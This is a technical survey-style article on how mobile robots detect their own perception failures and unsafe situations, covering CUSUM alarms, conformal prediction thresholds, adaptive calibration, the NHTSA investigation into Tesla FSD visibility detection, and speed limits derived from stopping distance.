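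A robot that covers the same ground every day can also check for changes since earlier visits. *Anytime online novelty and change detection for mobile robots* (2011) proposes comparing the current input with what the robot recorded earlier in the same area, as well as with its training data. If the input doesn't match, the robot can avoid the place or stop and ask a person for help. An overhanging load would stand out to the warehouse robot against yesterday's view of the same rack. The robot would also flag every pallet moved overnight, so the method probably works better for fixed features such as doors, barriers and floor markings.

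### Conflicting measurements

Comparing two sensors that measure the same thing in different ways can reveal errors in either one. Suppose the robot's wheel rotation indicates that it moved 1.5 metres in the last second, while successive laser scans indicate 1.2 metres. If the two normally differ by about 5 centimetres, a gap of 30 centimetres is a strong sign that something is wrong, even if the robot's cameras haven't detected the cause. The wheels may be slipping on a wet floor, in which case the robot will also need more room to brake.

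Comparing sensors can also reveal the glass door. The laser may measure six metres of free space because its beam passes through the glass, while an ultrasonic sensor receives an echo from one metre away. The comparison does not show which measurement is wrong, but the robot can act on the shorter distance until further measurements resolve the disagreement.

Comparing two sensors only works where both should detect the same object. The warehouse robot's scanner and camera cover different heights, so they should disagree about an overhanging load. An alarm on every such disagreement would go off whenever the camera correctly detected an overhanging load. Sensors can also agree and both be wrong, as two cameras may when low sun shines into both.

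Engineers can also detect anomalies by predicting how a machine will move and comparing the prediction with what happens. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a robotic crane that people operated by joystick. One network used recent movements to estimate properties such as motor strength, and another predicted the crane's next position. The system raised an alarm if the estimated properties departed from normal or if the prediction errors were unusually large. It divided each error by the uncertainty of the prediction, so that an error of a given size counted for less when the prediction was more uncertain.

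Beddow and colleagues trained the system in simulation and tested it on 240 runs of a physical crane. Eighty runs were normal, 40 included a blow to the load or its cable, and in 120 one motor ran at 0 to 75 percent of its proper speed. When only external cameras tracked the crane, the system recognised anomalies 26 percent better than the strongest alternative, and it identified the faulty motor in 88 percent of cases that resembled its training. With precise motion tracking, the advantage shrank to 3 percent. They removed runs in which something blocked a camera, so the results do not cover failures of perception.

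A mobile robot could use this method to notice a worn brake or a dragging wheel. The method is much less useful for detecting obstacles, because a robot heading for an overhanging load moves exactly as predicted until it hits it.

### Evidence that builds up over time

A single odd reading may be noise, while several moderately odd readings in a row usually mean something. The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, turns this into an alarm. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for continuous inspection. After each new score x, the software updates a running total S:

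S = max(0, S + x − k)

It raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k is the amount that the rule forgives at every reading, so ordinary scores pull the total back towards zero. With k = 0.5 and h = 2, five readings might go as follows:

| Reading | Score x | Total S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.5 (alarm) |

A simple threshold of 1.5 on each score would have raised no alarm here. But an isolated score of 2.2 would exceed that threshold while raising S only to 1.7, after which S would fall again.

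CUSUM delays the alarm. The score first exceeds k on the second reading, and the alarm comes three readings later. At two readings a second, the warehouse robot would travel 2.25 metres in that time. CUSUM therefore suits dangers that build up, such as a lens getting dirty or a position estimate drifting, but it is too slow for a person who steps out from behind a rack or a load that is visible for only half a second.

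Kang and Seo (2026), in *CUSP*, built such an alarm for a wheeled robot driving off-road. They trained it on drives in which a person took control before the robot got into trouble. The moment of takeover is a late label, because people usually watch a situation worsen before they act. Three annotators therefore reviewed the video and marked the first moment when continuing along the path would lead into the hazard, and Kang and Seo used the median of their three times.

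A network then learned to estimate, from the camera image, planned path and speed, the chance that such a moment would occur in each of the next eight half-second intervals, provided it had not occurred already. The software combines these chances into one score:

score = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₈)

If each chance were 5 percent, the score would be about 0.34. The score is not a true probability, because training gave extra weight to rare hazards. The software measures how far the score is above its usual value at that site and passes the result to CUSUM.

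Kang and Seo trained the network on 163 takeovers at six sites and tested it on 142 at five others. They set every method to a target of 10 false alarms an hour. One test site had bushes and tree trunks that visibly blocked the path. At the others, most of the danger came from sideways slopes and banks that looked drivable.

| Alarm | Detected at the site with visible obstructions (50 events) | Detected at the other four sites (92 events) | Total (142 events) |
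|---|---|---|---|
| CUSP | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| CUSP's scores with a simple threshold | 20 | 33 | 53 |
| CUSP trained on the moment of takeover | 17 | 17 | 34 |
| Terrain roughness combined with novelty | 16 | 10 | 26 |
| Distance from the images of normal driving | 20 | 4 | 24 |

The last row is the clearest evidence here that novelty and danger are different things. A score for unusual images detected a fair share of the bushes but only 4 of 92 events elsewhere. Kang and Seo make the same point about terrain. A robot may be safe on unfamiliar terrain, but unsafe on familiar terrain if it crosses at the wrong angle or speed.

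Adding up the evidence raised the number of detections from 53 to 85 without any change to the network, and 64 of the 85 alarms came more than two seconds before the person took over. That is good for a research system, but CUSP still missed 40 percent of the events, and only 22 percent of all events triggered an alarm within three seconds of the moment the annotators marked. At the three sites where a person drove by remote control, detection levelled off at about 60 percent however many false alarms Kang and Seo allowed. They suggest that the training data contained too few hazards of some kinds. The low camera also cannot show a ditch behind a crest until the robot is on it.

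Ten false alarms an hour per robot would be a heavy burden in a warehouse, since a fleet of 20 would produce 200 an hour. Kang and Seo also set each threshold from only two minutes of normal driving, which is shorter than the average of six minutes between alarms at that rate. The actual rate at the five sites ranged from 7.3 to 12.9 an hour.

### Erratic motion and stalled tasks

A robot that moves consistently can still fail by making no progress on its task. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, which checks separately for erratic behaviour and for lack of progress. Sentinel monitors learned controllers that plan a short sequence of motions, carry out part of it and then plan again. Consecutive plans overlap in time, so the software can measure how much they differ for the period they share. If the robot planned to pass a box on the left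 and a moment later plans to pass it on the right, the difference is large. Repeated large differences suggest that the controller is failing.

A controller that repeats the same useless motion passes this check because its plans are consistent with each other. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model, a network that processes images and text together, to assess from camera images whether the task is progressing. Neither check needs examples of failure, which are difficult to collect on a physical robot. Agia tested Sentinel on simulated tasks that included closing a box and covering an object, and on a physical robot that pushed a chair under a table.

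Checking both plan consistency and progress makes sense for a warehouse robot, because its deliveries have a clear end. If the robot has tried to enter the same aisle for a minute and is no closer to its station, something has gone wrong even if every image looks normal. But a failure to progress mostly wastes time. Neither check would catch a robot that is about to drive confidently into an overhanging load, because its plans are consistent and it is still moving towards its goal.

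### Assessing the whole task

Someone deciding whether to send a robot on a job wants to know how likely the job is to go well. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, propose to answer this with "factorized machine self-confidence", a set of five scores:

- the expected outcome of the task
- the quality of the planning algorithm
- the validity of the robot's model and data
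- the match between the robot's objective and what the user wants
- the robot's past experience with similar tasks

They have worked out methods for the expected outcome and the quality of the planner.

To assess the expected outcome, the software simulates the task many times and compares each result with the minimum the user will accept. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) describes dividing the average excess over the minimum by the average shortfall, with both averages taken over all runs. If eight of ten simulated deliveries beat the minimum by 2 points and two fall short by 4, the averages are 1.6 and 0.8, so the ratio is 2. The software then converts the ratio to a fixed scale, for example from −1 to +1.

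This ratio can hide how severe a single failure is. If nine deliveries beat the minimum by 2 points and one falls short by 9, the average gain and shortfall across all ten are 1.8 and 0.9, and the ratio is again 2. Modest delays on two trips could therefore give the same score as a serious accident on one, unless the designers assign the accident a very large penalty or assess injuries separately.

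The software scores the planner by comparing its results with those expected from a slower algorithm that the designers trust. The slower algorithm would take too long to run on the robot, so a model trained beforehand predicts how well it would have done.

Israelsen tested the two scores with 255 paid online participants, who each made 40 decisions about whether to send out a simulated delivery truck that had to avoid a motorcycle gang. Those who received either score or both did substantially better than those who received neither, and took about as long to decide. It was less clear that they trusted the truck more. This suggests that people can use such scores, at least when the scores are right. Both calculations assume that the robot's model describes the task perfectly. If the warehouse robot's map shows a clear aisle, every simulated trip down that aisle will succeed, even if something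 is hanging off the rack in the real one.

An assessment made before the robot sets off can also go out of date. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) have the robot repeat the assessment only when its observations differ too much from its predictions. They measure the difference with a surprise index, the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. Suppose the warehouse robot predicts that it will meet no blocked aisles with probability 0.70, one with 0.20, two with 0.07 and three with 0.03. Meeting one gives an index of 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.10, which is above the threshold of 0.05. Meeting two gives 0.03, which is below the threshold, so the robot simulates the rest of the job again from its current position and updates its estimate of success.

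In one simulation, a robot attempted 100 deliveries under each condition, carrying cargo to one of three goals on a grid with craters and dust zones. When the obstacles did not move, reassessing made no difference compared with assessing once at the start. When the obstacles moved after departure, the robot that reassessed completed significantly more deliveries than one that assessed only once or one that chose its goal at random.

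The method saves computation, and a robot could use it to turn back before reaching a hazard. But in the simulation, only the robot's map was wrong; it could count every crater within 10 squares, and its model of its own motion was exact. A real robot whose camera model misses an obstacle sees the empty aisle it predicted, so the surprise index stays high and the robot does not reassess.

### Tesla's detection of poor visibility

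Cars on public roads already rely on a detector of this kind. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and intervene when necessary. Its "degradation detection system" is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is no longer good enough and alert the driver. FOX 29's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, reports that Tesla introduced the system when it switched from cameras and radar to cameras alone. Glare does not blind radar, so the switch also removed a sensor whose measurements could have contradicted the cameras.

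The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024, after reports of four crashes in reduced visibility. It began the next stage, an engineering analysis, on 18 March 2026, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). By then NHTSA had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

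NHTSA is asking whether the system detects the loss of visibility and alerts the driver with enough time to respond. In the crashes that the agency had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, including sun glare and fog, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, according to the filing as quoted in Briefly's *Teslas full self driving is on the cusp of a recall*. Kang and Seo cite 2.5 seconds as the time that road designers allow a driver to react to an unexpected hazard, and a car at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 70 metres in that time. An alarm one second before impact would count as a detection in many research papers but would be of little use to the driver.

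The investigation was still open on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla a further request for information. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) describes the subject as a "potential failure", so the agency had not yet finally determined that there was a defect. An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall. The letter contained 24 requests with a deadline of 12 August, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Electrek. One request is for all material connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA is also examining a 2024 change in which Tesla turned the visibility alert from red to yellow and removed the sound.

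## Setting the alarm threshold

To turn a measure such as the disagreement between models or the novelty of an image into an alarm, engineers must choose a threshold. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the threshold from past dangerous cases so that the alarm misses a new, comparable case with at most a chosen probability. Trying several values and keeping the one that works best in tests puts no such limit on missed dangers. Conformal prediction can work with a few dozen dangerous cases, which is useful because they are rare and expensive to collect.

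### A threshold from 19 unsafe cases

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses the method to limit a robot's miss rate. Their approach requires a safety score that the robot can compute in advance, where low values mean danger. For the warehouse robot, this could be the clearance its software predicts between its path and the nearest object. The approach also requires a definition of "unsafe" that someone can check afterwards, such as a true clearance under 10 centimetres.

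The engineers collect N unsafe cases and sort their scores from lowest to highest. For a target miss rate ε, the robot raises an alarm whenever a new score is at or below the score with rank k:

k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

To prove this, suppose the next unsafe case is exchangeable with the N old ones, meaning that the N + 1 cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the combined ranking. It falls in the lowest k places with probability k / (N + 1), which is at least 1 − ε because k was rounded up. A score in any of those places is at or below the threshold, so the robot raises an alarm. The probability of a miss is therefore at most ε.

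With a target of 5 percent and 19 cases, k is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. The robot misses a new unsafe case only if that case scores higher than all 19, which happens with a probability of one in 20. With 39 cases, k is 38 and the threshold is the second-highest score. The robot then misses a new unsafe case only if the case's score ranks in the top two of all 40, which again happens with a probability of 5 percent. With 18 cases, k is 19 but there are only 18 scores, so the robot could meet the target only by raising an alarm every time.

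The extra cases leave the promised miss rate unchanged, but they prevent one odd case from setting the threshold. Suppose the camera model failed to detect an overhanging load in one case and predicted a clearance of 2 metres, while the next-highest score was 0.3 metres. With 39 cases, the robot raises an alarm when the predicted clearance is 0.3 metres or less. With only 19 cases, including the odd one, the threshold would be 2 metres and the alarm would go off in every aisle.

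Luo and colleagues round down in their own version, which allows a miss rate of up to ε + 1 / (N + 1). They compensate by aiming for a smaller ε, and find that about 30 unsafe cases are enough for a 5 percent target. They also prove that any rule that uses only the ranking of the scores has a false alarm rate of at least 1 − (N + 1) × ε, so a very strict target causes many false alarms when the dataset is small. With 19 unsafe cases and a target of 1 percent, at least 80 percent of safe situations would trigger an alarm.

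The 5 percent is also an average over all the sets of 19 cases that the engineers could have collected. They have only one set, and its highest score may happen to be too low. The chance that the robot's actual miss rate exceeds 5 percent is 0.95^19, or about 38 percent. To reduce that chance to 5 percent while still using the highest score, they would need 59 cases. That is still not many, and a manufacturer that sells one design with one threshold should probably collect them.

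### Driving and grasping

Luo and colleagues tested their rule on recorded driving, including 952 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore. An existing program predicted the paths of other road users, and the score was their predicted distance from the car, weighted so that those directly ahead counted as closer. A case was unsafe if the true weighted distance fell below a set limit, so unsafe cases were close approaches and not necessarily crashes. The calibration data contained 50 to 70 unsafe cases. Averaged over 100 random splits of the data, the miss rate stayed within the bound, and the false alarm rate was well below 1 percent.

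They also tried the rule on a network that predicts whether a robot gripper will manage to pick up an object. With ε at 5 percent, the miss rate was 5 percent and the false alarm rate was 11 percent. With ε at 10 percent, the figures were 10 and 4 percent.

They then replaced the network's predictions with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within the bound, but between 90 and 95 percent of good grasps triggered an alarm. The bound still held because its proof does not depend on the quality of the score. A useless score can meet a 5 percent target if the alarm goes off about 95 percent of the time, so judging an alarm requires its false alarm rate as well as its guaranteed miss rate.

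Many robot monitors use conformal prediction to limit false alarms rather than misses. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) and *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) both describe thresholds set from successful runs alone, and Agia takes the same approach for Sentinel's check on inconsistent plans. With such a threshold, at most a chosen share of new successful runs will trigger an alarm at any point during the run. This doesn't limit the miss rate, so buyers of a "conformally calibrated" monitor should ask whether the guarantee covers false alarms or misses.

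### Learning from a person who stops the robot

Sometimes nobody can write a formula for danger. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watches the robot's runs, often in simulation, and stops each one when it first looks unsafe. The software stores the robot's state at each stop, such as its position and speed or a compressed camera image. In operation, it raises an alarm when the current state is within a distance r of any stored state.

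To choose r, the software measures the distance from each stored stop to the nearest other stop and sorts these distances from smallest to largest. It then takes the one with rank (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. With 19 stops and a 5 percent target, r is the largest of the 19 distances. Feldman and colleagues prove that the stored stops can also be used for calibration, so none have to be set aside for it, as the usual procedure would require. They also reduce false alarms by subtracting the distance to the nearest state in a safe run from the distance to the nearest stop.

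The guarantee covers whole runs, although the software checks the score many times in each. Every unsafe run ends at its first unsafe state, so it contributes one stop. A run with no alarm at all also has no alarm at that final state, which happens with probability at most ε. An alarm at the last moment counts as a success, so for a warehouse robot that needs room to brake, the person would have to stop the runs early, or someone would have to mark an earlier point in each recording.

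In one simulation, the controller of a quadcopter (a drone with four rotors) had no information about four obstacles, and 52 percent of flights ended in a collision. Feldman and colleagues calibrated the alarm with 25 collisions and a target miss rate of 20 percent, so at most about 10 percent of all flights should have ended in a collision without warning. None of the 50 test flights with the alarm did. In another simulation, the quadcopter used camera images to fly through a gate. One of the researchers stopped 45 of 200 flights because they seemed likely to miss it. The team used 30 of those stops to set the alarm, and its average miss rate stayed below the target for every method of compressing the images.

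When the controller responded to the alarm by following a recorded safe flight, collisions fell from 52 to 14 percent. They fell only to 32 percent when it just avoided the suspect region, because the remaining collisions were concentrated at the corners of obstacles, outside that region.

A researcher marked 52 of 100 simulated quadcopter flights as unsafe. The modified controller then made 30 flights on a physical quadcopter between six pairs of start and goal positions. It avoided some of the behaviour the researcher had objected to, such as flying low over a table or through a ladder. But the danger score sometimes crossed the alarm threshold, which had not happened in simulation with the same controller. A motion-capture system supplied the quadcopter's position, so these flights provide little evidence about errors in perception.

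### Perceive with Confidence

The collisions at the corners show a general difficulty with calibration. Acting on an alarm changes where the robot goes, and the calibration cases may not represent the situations it then meets. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) addresses this for a robot crossing a room full of chairs.

A pre-trained network uses depth-camera measurements to draw a three-dimensional box around each object it detects. Some boxes are too small or misplaced, so Dixit and colleagues enlarge every box by the same margin, and the robot treats the enlarged boxes as solid. They choose the margin by conformal prediction, so it serves as an alarm threshold.

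Driving the robot through practice rooms and recording how far the boxes fall short of the real chairs may produce too small a margin, because the new margin alters the robot's route. A robot that used to pass a chair on the left may now pass it on the right and view it from an angle missing from the calibration data, where the box may fall further short. Dixit and colleagues call this closed-loop distribution shift. Collecting new data with the new margin would not solve the problem, because recalibrating could change the route again.

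Their remedy is to make the calibration independent of the route:

1. In each practice room, the software computes the network's boxes from a fixed set of 2,000 sampled robot positions.
2. It finds the smallest margin that would make the boxes cover every visible chair from all of those positions. This worst-case margin is the room's score.
3. It sorts the scores of all the rooms and takes the one at the rank that conformal prediction gives. High scores mean danger here, so a new room's score should be at or below the chosen margin.

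Each room counts as one case, no matter how many images the robot takes in it. With a target failure rate of 15 percent, the enlarged boxes should cover the visible chairs from every sampled position in at least 85 percent of new rooms. The robot can choose any route between those positions without weakening the guarantee.

Dixit and colleagues calibrated with 400 simulated rooms, each 8 metres square and containing one to five chairs modelled on real furniture. They wanted 99 percent confidence that the miss rate would be at most 15 percent for their own set of 400 rooms, not just on average over possible sets. By their formula, this meant calibrating for a miss rate of about 11 percent. The resulting margin was 0.73 metres on each side (0.75 according to an appendix), which would turn a chair half a metre wide into an obstacle almost 2 metres wide.

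The robot recovers much of this space as it moves. Once a spot lies outside the enlarged boxes in any one view, the software treats it as free from then on, because the guarantee covers all the positions in a room together. A planner then keeps the robot inside the known free space and out of any state from which a collision would be unavoidable. If the planner succeeds, the robot can collide only in rooms where the boxes fail.

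The simulated tests used 100 new rooms. A "missed obstacle" means the robot's map showed part of a chair as free space at some point. For comparison, Dixit and colleagues also calibrated a margin on average errors across positions, and this margin was only 0.05 metres. They then repeated the test with a planner that gave ten times as much weight to the remaining distance to the goal.

| Margin | Planner | Rooms with a missed obstacle | Rooms with a collision |
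|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Original | 0% | 0% |
| Worst case | More weight on the goal | 2% | 0% |
| Average | Original | 54% | 14% |
| Average | More weight on the goal | 64% | 2% |

With the average margin, the second planner had fewer collisions even though the robot missed obstacles in more rooms. A low collision rate can depend on the routes one planner happens to choose, so a software update could raise it. The worst-case margin kept the rates of both collisions and missed obstacles low with either planner.

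Setting rooms aside for calibration can help more than using them for further training. When Dixit and colleagues used 200 of the rooms to train the network further and 200 to calibrate it, the margin shrank to 0.64 metres and the robot reached its goal in 94 percent of test rooms. With 300 for training and 100 for calibration, the margin grew to 0.93 metres and the robot reached its goal in only 76 percent.

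They then tested a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot in 30 arrangements of four to eight real chairs that had not appeared in calibration. The robot walked at up to 0.8 metres per second, and sensed and computed entirely on board. With the margin from simulation, it stayed safe in 27 of the 30 trials. With a comparison margin of 0.02 metres, again based on average errors, its perception missed obstacles in every trial, and it hit a chair in half of them.

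That is a large improvement on a physical machine, and few methods of this kind get so far. But the result is a weak check on the 85 percent guarantee, because 27 successes in 30 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 73 to 98 percent. The real rooms also contained more chairs than most of the simulated ones, so the two were not strictly comparable. A warehouse could not accept a robot that hit something in one aisle out of ten, and the guarantee covers only stationary obstacles.

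### Where the guarantee stops

A conformal guarantee covers the average over comparable cases, so the miss rate can still be dangerously high in one condition. Suppose 90 percent of the warehouse robot's unsafe situations occur in ordinary light, where it misses 1 percent of them, and 10 percent occur in glare, where it misses 41 percent. The overall miss rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 41 = 5 percent, which is exactly the target. Engineers can calibrate each condition separately, but they then need at least 19 unsafe cases from each, and the robot has to recognise which condition it is in.

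The guarantee also weakens under distribution shift. If a tenth of the unsafe situations are of a kind missing from the calibration cases, and the robot misses all of those, its miss rate rises from 5 to 14.5 percent. Feldman and colleagues tested the effect of distribution shift in their quadcopter simulation with a 5 percent target. When all the calibration flights started in one half of the room, the miss rate rose as more test flights started in the other half. When a quarter of the calibration flights started in that other half, the miss rate stayed near 5 percent even if every test flight started there. Including even a few examples of each kind of danger in the calibration cases therefore helps considerably.

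The threshold in Luo and colleagues' rule depends only on the unsafe cases, so a change in how often danger occurs does not by itself affect it. Engineers can therefore stage as many unsafe cases as they like, but these must resemble the real ones. An overhanging load that engineers place in good light on a quiet afternoon may be much easier to detect than one that slips during a busy shift.

Several robots can also miss the same danger at once. Suppose 20 robots work in one warehouse, and each misses 5 percent of unsafe situations. The misses could be scattered, or all 20 robots could fail on the same sunny morning and miss nothing on 19 cloudy ones. Both patterns would satisfy the guarantee. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may reassure an individual driver more than a company with a large fleet.

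They argue that the problem is small in practice because the miss rate varied little between their random splits of the driving data. At a target of 6 percent, for example, its variance was 0.0014, a standard deviation of under 4 percentage points. But they took only one road user's path from each scene so that the cases would be unrelated. Their result is therefore weak evidence about 20 robots running the same software under the same skylight, whose misses may be related.

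### Thresholds that adapt

Engineers can also let the threshold change as the robot works. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the standard method. It applies to predictions that come with a margin of error, such as a forecast of where a forklift will be in a tenth of a second. Once the true position is known, the software records an error of 1 if it fell outside the margin and 0 if it fell inside. It then updates the error rate a that it uses to set the next margin:

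new a = old a + γ × (target − error)

The step size γ controls how fast the margin adapts, and Gibbs and Candès used 0.005. With a target of 5 percent, each error lowers a by 0.475 percentage points, which widens the margin. Each success raises a by 0.025 points and narrows the margin, so it takes 19 successes to offset one error.

This removes the need for comparable cases. If *a* starts at the target, the share of errors after *T* predictions differs from the target by at most (0.95 + 0.005) / (0.005 × *T*), or 191 / *T*, whatever happens in the surroundings. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on share prices. Its error rate stayed close to the target through the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed version failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae.

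However, the new guarantee applies only to the long-run average. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) points out that such methods give up the guarantee at each time step. The bound comes within 1 percentage point of the target after 19,100 predictions. A robot that predicts a forklift's position ten times a second makes that many in 32 minutes, but its errors could all come in the first minute after the forklift does something new.

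The method also assumes that the robot finds out whether each prediction was right. For a forklift that the robot can see, the next scan shows where it went. But the robot usually doesn't find out about an obstacle that its camera model missed unless it hits something, so the value of a would drift up as if nothing had been missed. To get the same bound when adapting a miss rate this way, the robot would need 19,100 unsafe situations with known outcomes, which no warehouse operator would accept.

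Delayed feedback slows the process further. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) studies predictions several steps ahead, whose outcomes arrive only after the robot has made more predictions. It shows that the updates then split into separate sequences. With a delay of five steps, the update for step 6 depends on the outcome of step 1 and ignores steps 2 to 5. A robot that predicts 2 seconds ahead, ten times a second, would have 20 such sequences, each updated once every 2 seconds, so the 32 minutes would become more than ten hours.

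El Halabi and Brandt suggest comparing the feedback delay with how long past errors remain informative. Feedback that is 2 seconds old may be useful for a forklift on a long straight run, but much less useful for one that keeps changing direction. In their simulations, the ratio of the two times predicted performance well for one type of time pattern and less well for two others.

Adaptive methods suit motion errors well because a robot that measures its own position can calculate at every step how far it strayed from the plan. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) uses one to set the safety margin in a motion controller. In simulation, a mobile robot had to pass one round obstacle while random disturbances pushed it off course. The adaptive controller succeeded in all 100 runs with each of three kinds of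 noise, while a controller that ignored the disturbances failed in all of them. The obstacle's position was known throughout, and there was no test on a physical robot.

Other researchers have applied adaptive methods to learned components. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) combines these methods with learned safety filters, which change a motion command as little as needed to prevent a collision. *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses them to allow for errors in a network that predicts the results of the robot's actions. Both rely on the same long-run guarantee, so they too need the true outcome soon after each prediction.

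### From percentages to hours of operation

Even a low false alarm rate per check can produce many false alarms in an hour. Suppose the warehouse robot checks its score ten times a second and the false alarm rate is 0.1 percent per check. It makes 36,000 checks an hour, so it raises 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds on average. Successive images are similar, so the alarms would probably come in bursts, and staff might notice fewer separate stops. To average one false alarm an hour, the rate would have to be below 0.003 percent per check. This is a good reason to calibrate over whole runs, as Agia and Feldman and colleagues do, instead of over single images.

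Misses need a similar sum. Suppose the robot has 20 encounters an hour with people or obstacles that its safety scanner cannot detect. In 1 percent of them, glare or dirt degrades the camera image, and the self-assessment misses 5 percent of those. One miss in ten ends in contact, because the person usually steps aside or the robot happens to pass clear. The contact rate is then:

20 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.001 per hour

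That is one contact per 1,000 hours, or about 40 a year for a fleet of 20 robots that would each work 2,000 hours a year. The inputs are invented, but none is extreme, and the 5 percent miss rate is a common target in this research.

Safety functions on mobile robots often have to meet performance level d, which allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. The contact rate is 1,000 times higher, but the two rates can be compared only in magnitude because the limit counts dangerous failures of the control system, not contacts with people. A robot can touch someone while its control system works as designed, and not every failure happens near a person.

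To close that gap through the miss rate alone, the engineers would have to reduce the rate from 5 percent to 0.005 percent. The conformal rule would then require at least 19,999 unsafe cases, all comparable to those the robot will meet in use. Cleaning the lenses, shading the loading doors or driving more slowly when the image is poor would reduce the other numbers in the calculation, and would probably cost far less.

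## Slowing down and switching to a fallback

An alarm is useful only if the robot's response reduces the danger. The simplest response is to slow down, which can help even when the robot has no information about what is wrong. The robot can also stop using a sensor that has become unreliable and carry on with a simpler behaviour. Both responses depend on the alarm, so engineers add an underlying layer that limits the robot's motion at all times.

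### Stopping distance

When an obstacle comes into view, the robot keeps moving at full speed until its sensors and software have responded, and then it brakes. With constant braking:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking)

Suppose the warehouse robot takes 0.4 seconds to react and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Distance while reacting | Distance while braking | Stopping distance | Kinetic energy |
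|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 0.60 m | 0.75 m | 1.35 m | 170 J |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.33 m | 0.73 m | 75 J |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.20 m | 0.08 m | 0.28 m | 19 J |
| 0.3 m/s | 0.12 m | 0.03 m | 0.15 m | 7 J |

Slowing from 1.5 to 0.5 metres per second cuts the stopping distance by 79 percent and the kinetic energy to a ninth. If the robot never detects an obstacle, only the lower energy helps, because the robot doesn't brake before hitting it.

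Engineers can also use the formula in reverse to find the highest speed from which the robot can stop within a given distance. If the camera model reliably detects overhanging loads only within half a metre in dim light, that speed is 0.76 metres per second. Setting the speed this way seems better than using a single fixed "slow" speed, but engineers first have to measure the reliable detection range in each condition.

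Reaction time depends on the sensor. Kidman (2018), in *How AGV protective fields influence productivity*, explains that a safety laser scanner normally responds only after detecting an object in two successive scans, and that engineers may require more scans where there is dust or vibration. Each extra scan adds about 12 centimetres to the warehouse robot's stopping distance at full speed. Large learned models take far longer. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) describes a robot whose vision-language model needed about 3 seconds to interpret a scene. With a range of 4 metres and a top speed of 0.35 metres per second, the robot had time to assess an obstacle three times before reaching it.

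Braking varies too, and if a wet floor halved the warehouse robot's braking, the robot would need 2.1 metres to stop from full speed. Distance to an obstacle alone therefore doesn't determine whether the robot is safe. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) points out that a robot may still be some way from an obstacle but already unable to avoid it because of its speed, its heading or the obstacle's motion.

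### Speed that depends on uncertainty

A planner can choose the speed continuously instead of switching between a normal and a slow speed. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues did this in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017) by penalising uncertainty more heavily at high speed. Their robots learned to avoid obstacles partly by hitting them, so the aim was to keep those collisions gentle.

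An ensemble with dropout produced a set of raw collision scores for each possible motion. A logistic function, L(y) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʸ), turns a raw score into a probability between 0 and 1. Kahn and colleagues added a multiple λ of the scores' standard deviation to their mean before the conversion:

cautious probability = L(mean score + λ × standard deviation)

collision cost = weight × cautious probability × speed²

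Suppose the mean score is −3 and λ is 1. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the cautious probability is L(−2.5), or 0.076. With a standard deviation of 2, it is L(−1), or 0.27, which is 3.5 times as high. To keep the collision cost the same, the robot has to reduce its squared speed by that factor, slowing from 1.5 to about 0.8 metres per second. Its stopping distance falls from 1.35 to 0.53 metres. The real planner also counted the cost of missing its target speed and picked the motion with the lowest total, so the slowdown depended on how the costs were weighted.

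Kahn and colleagues added the deviation before the conversion because the logistic function flattens out near 0 and 1. If the mean score is −6 and the deviation is 2, the scores one deviation from the mean, −8 and −4, convert to probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.018. These probabilities are so close that a penalty based on their spread would be almost zero, even though the scores differ a lot.

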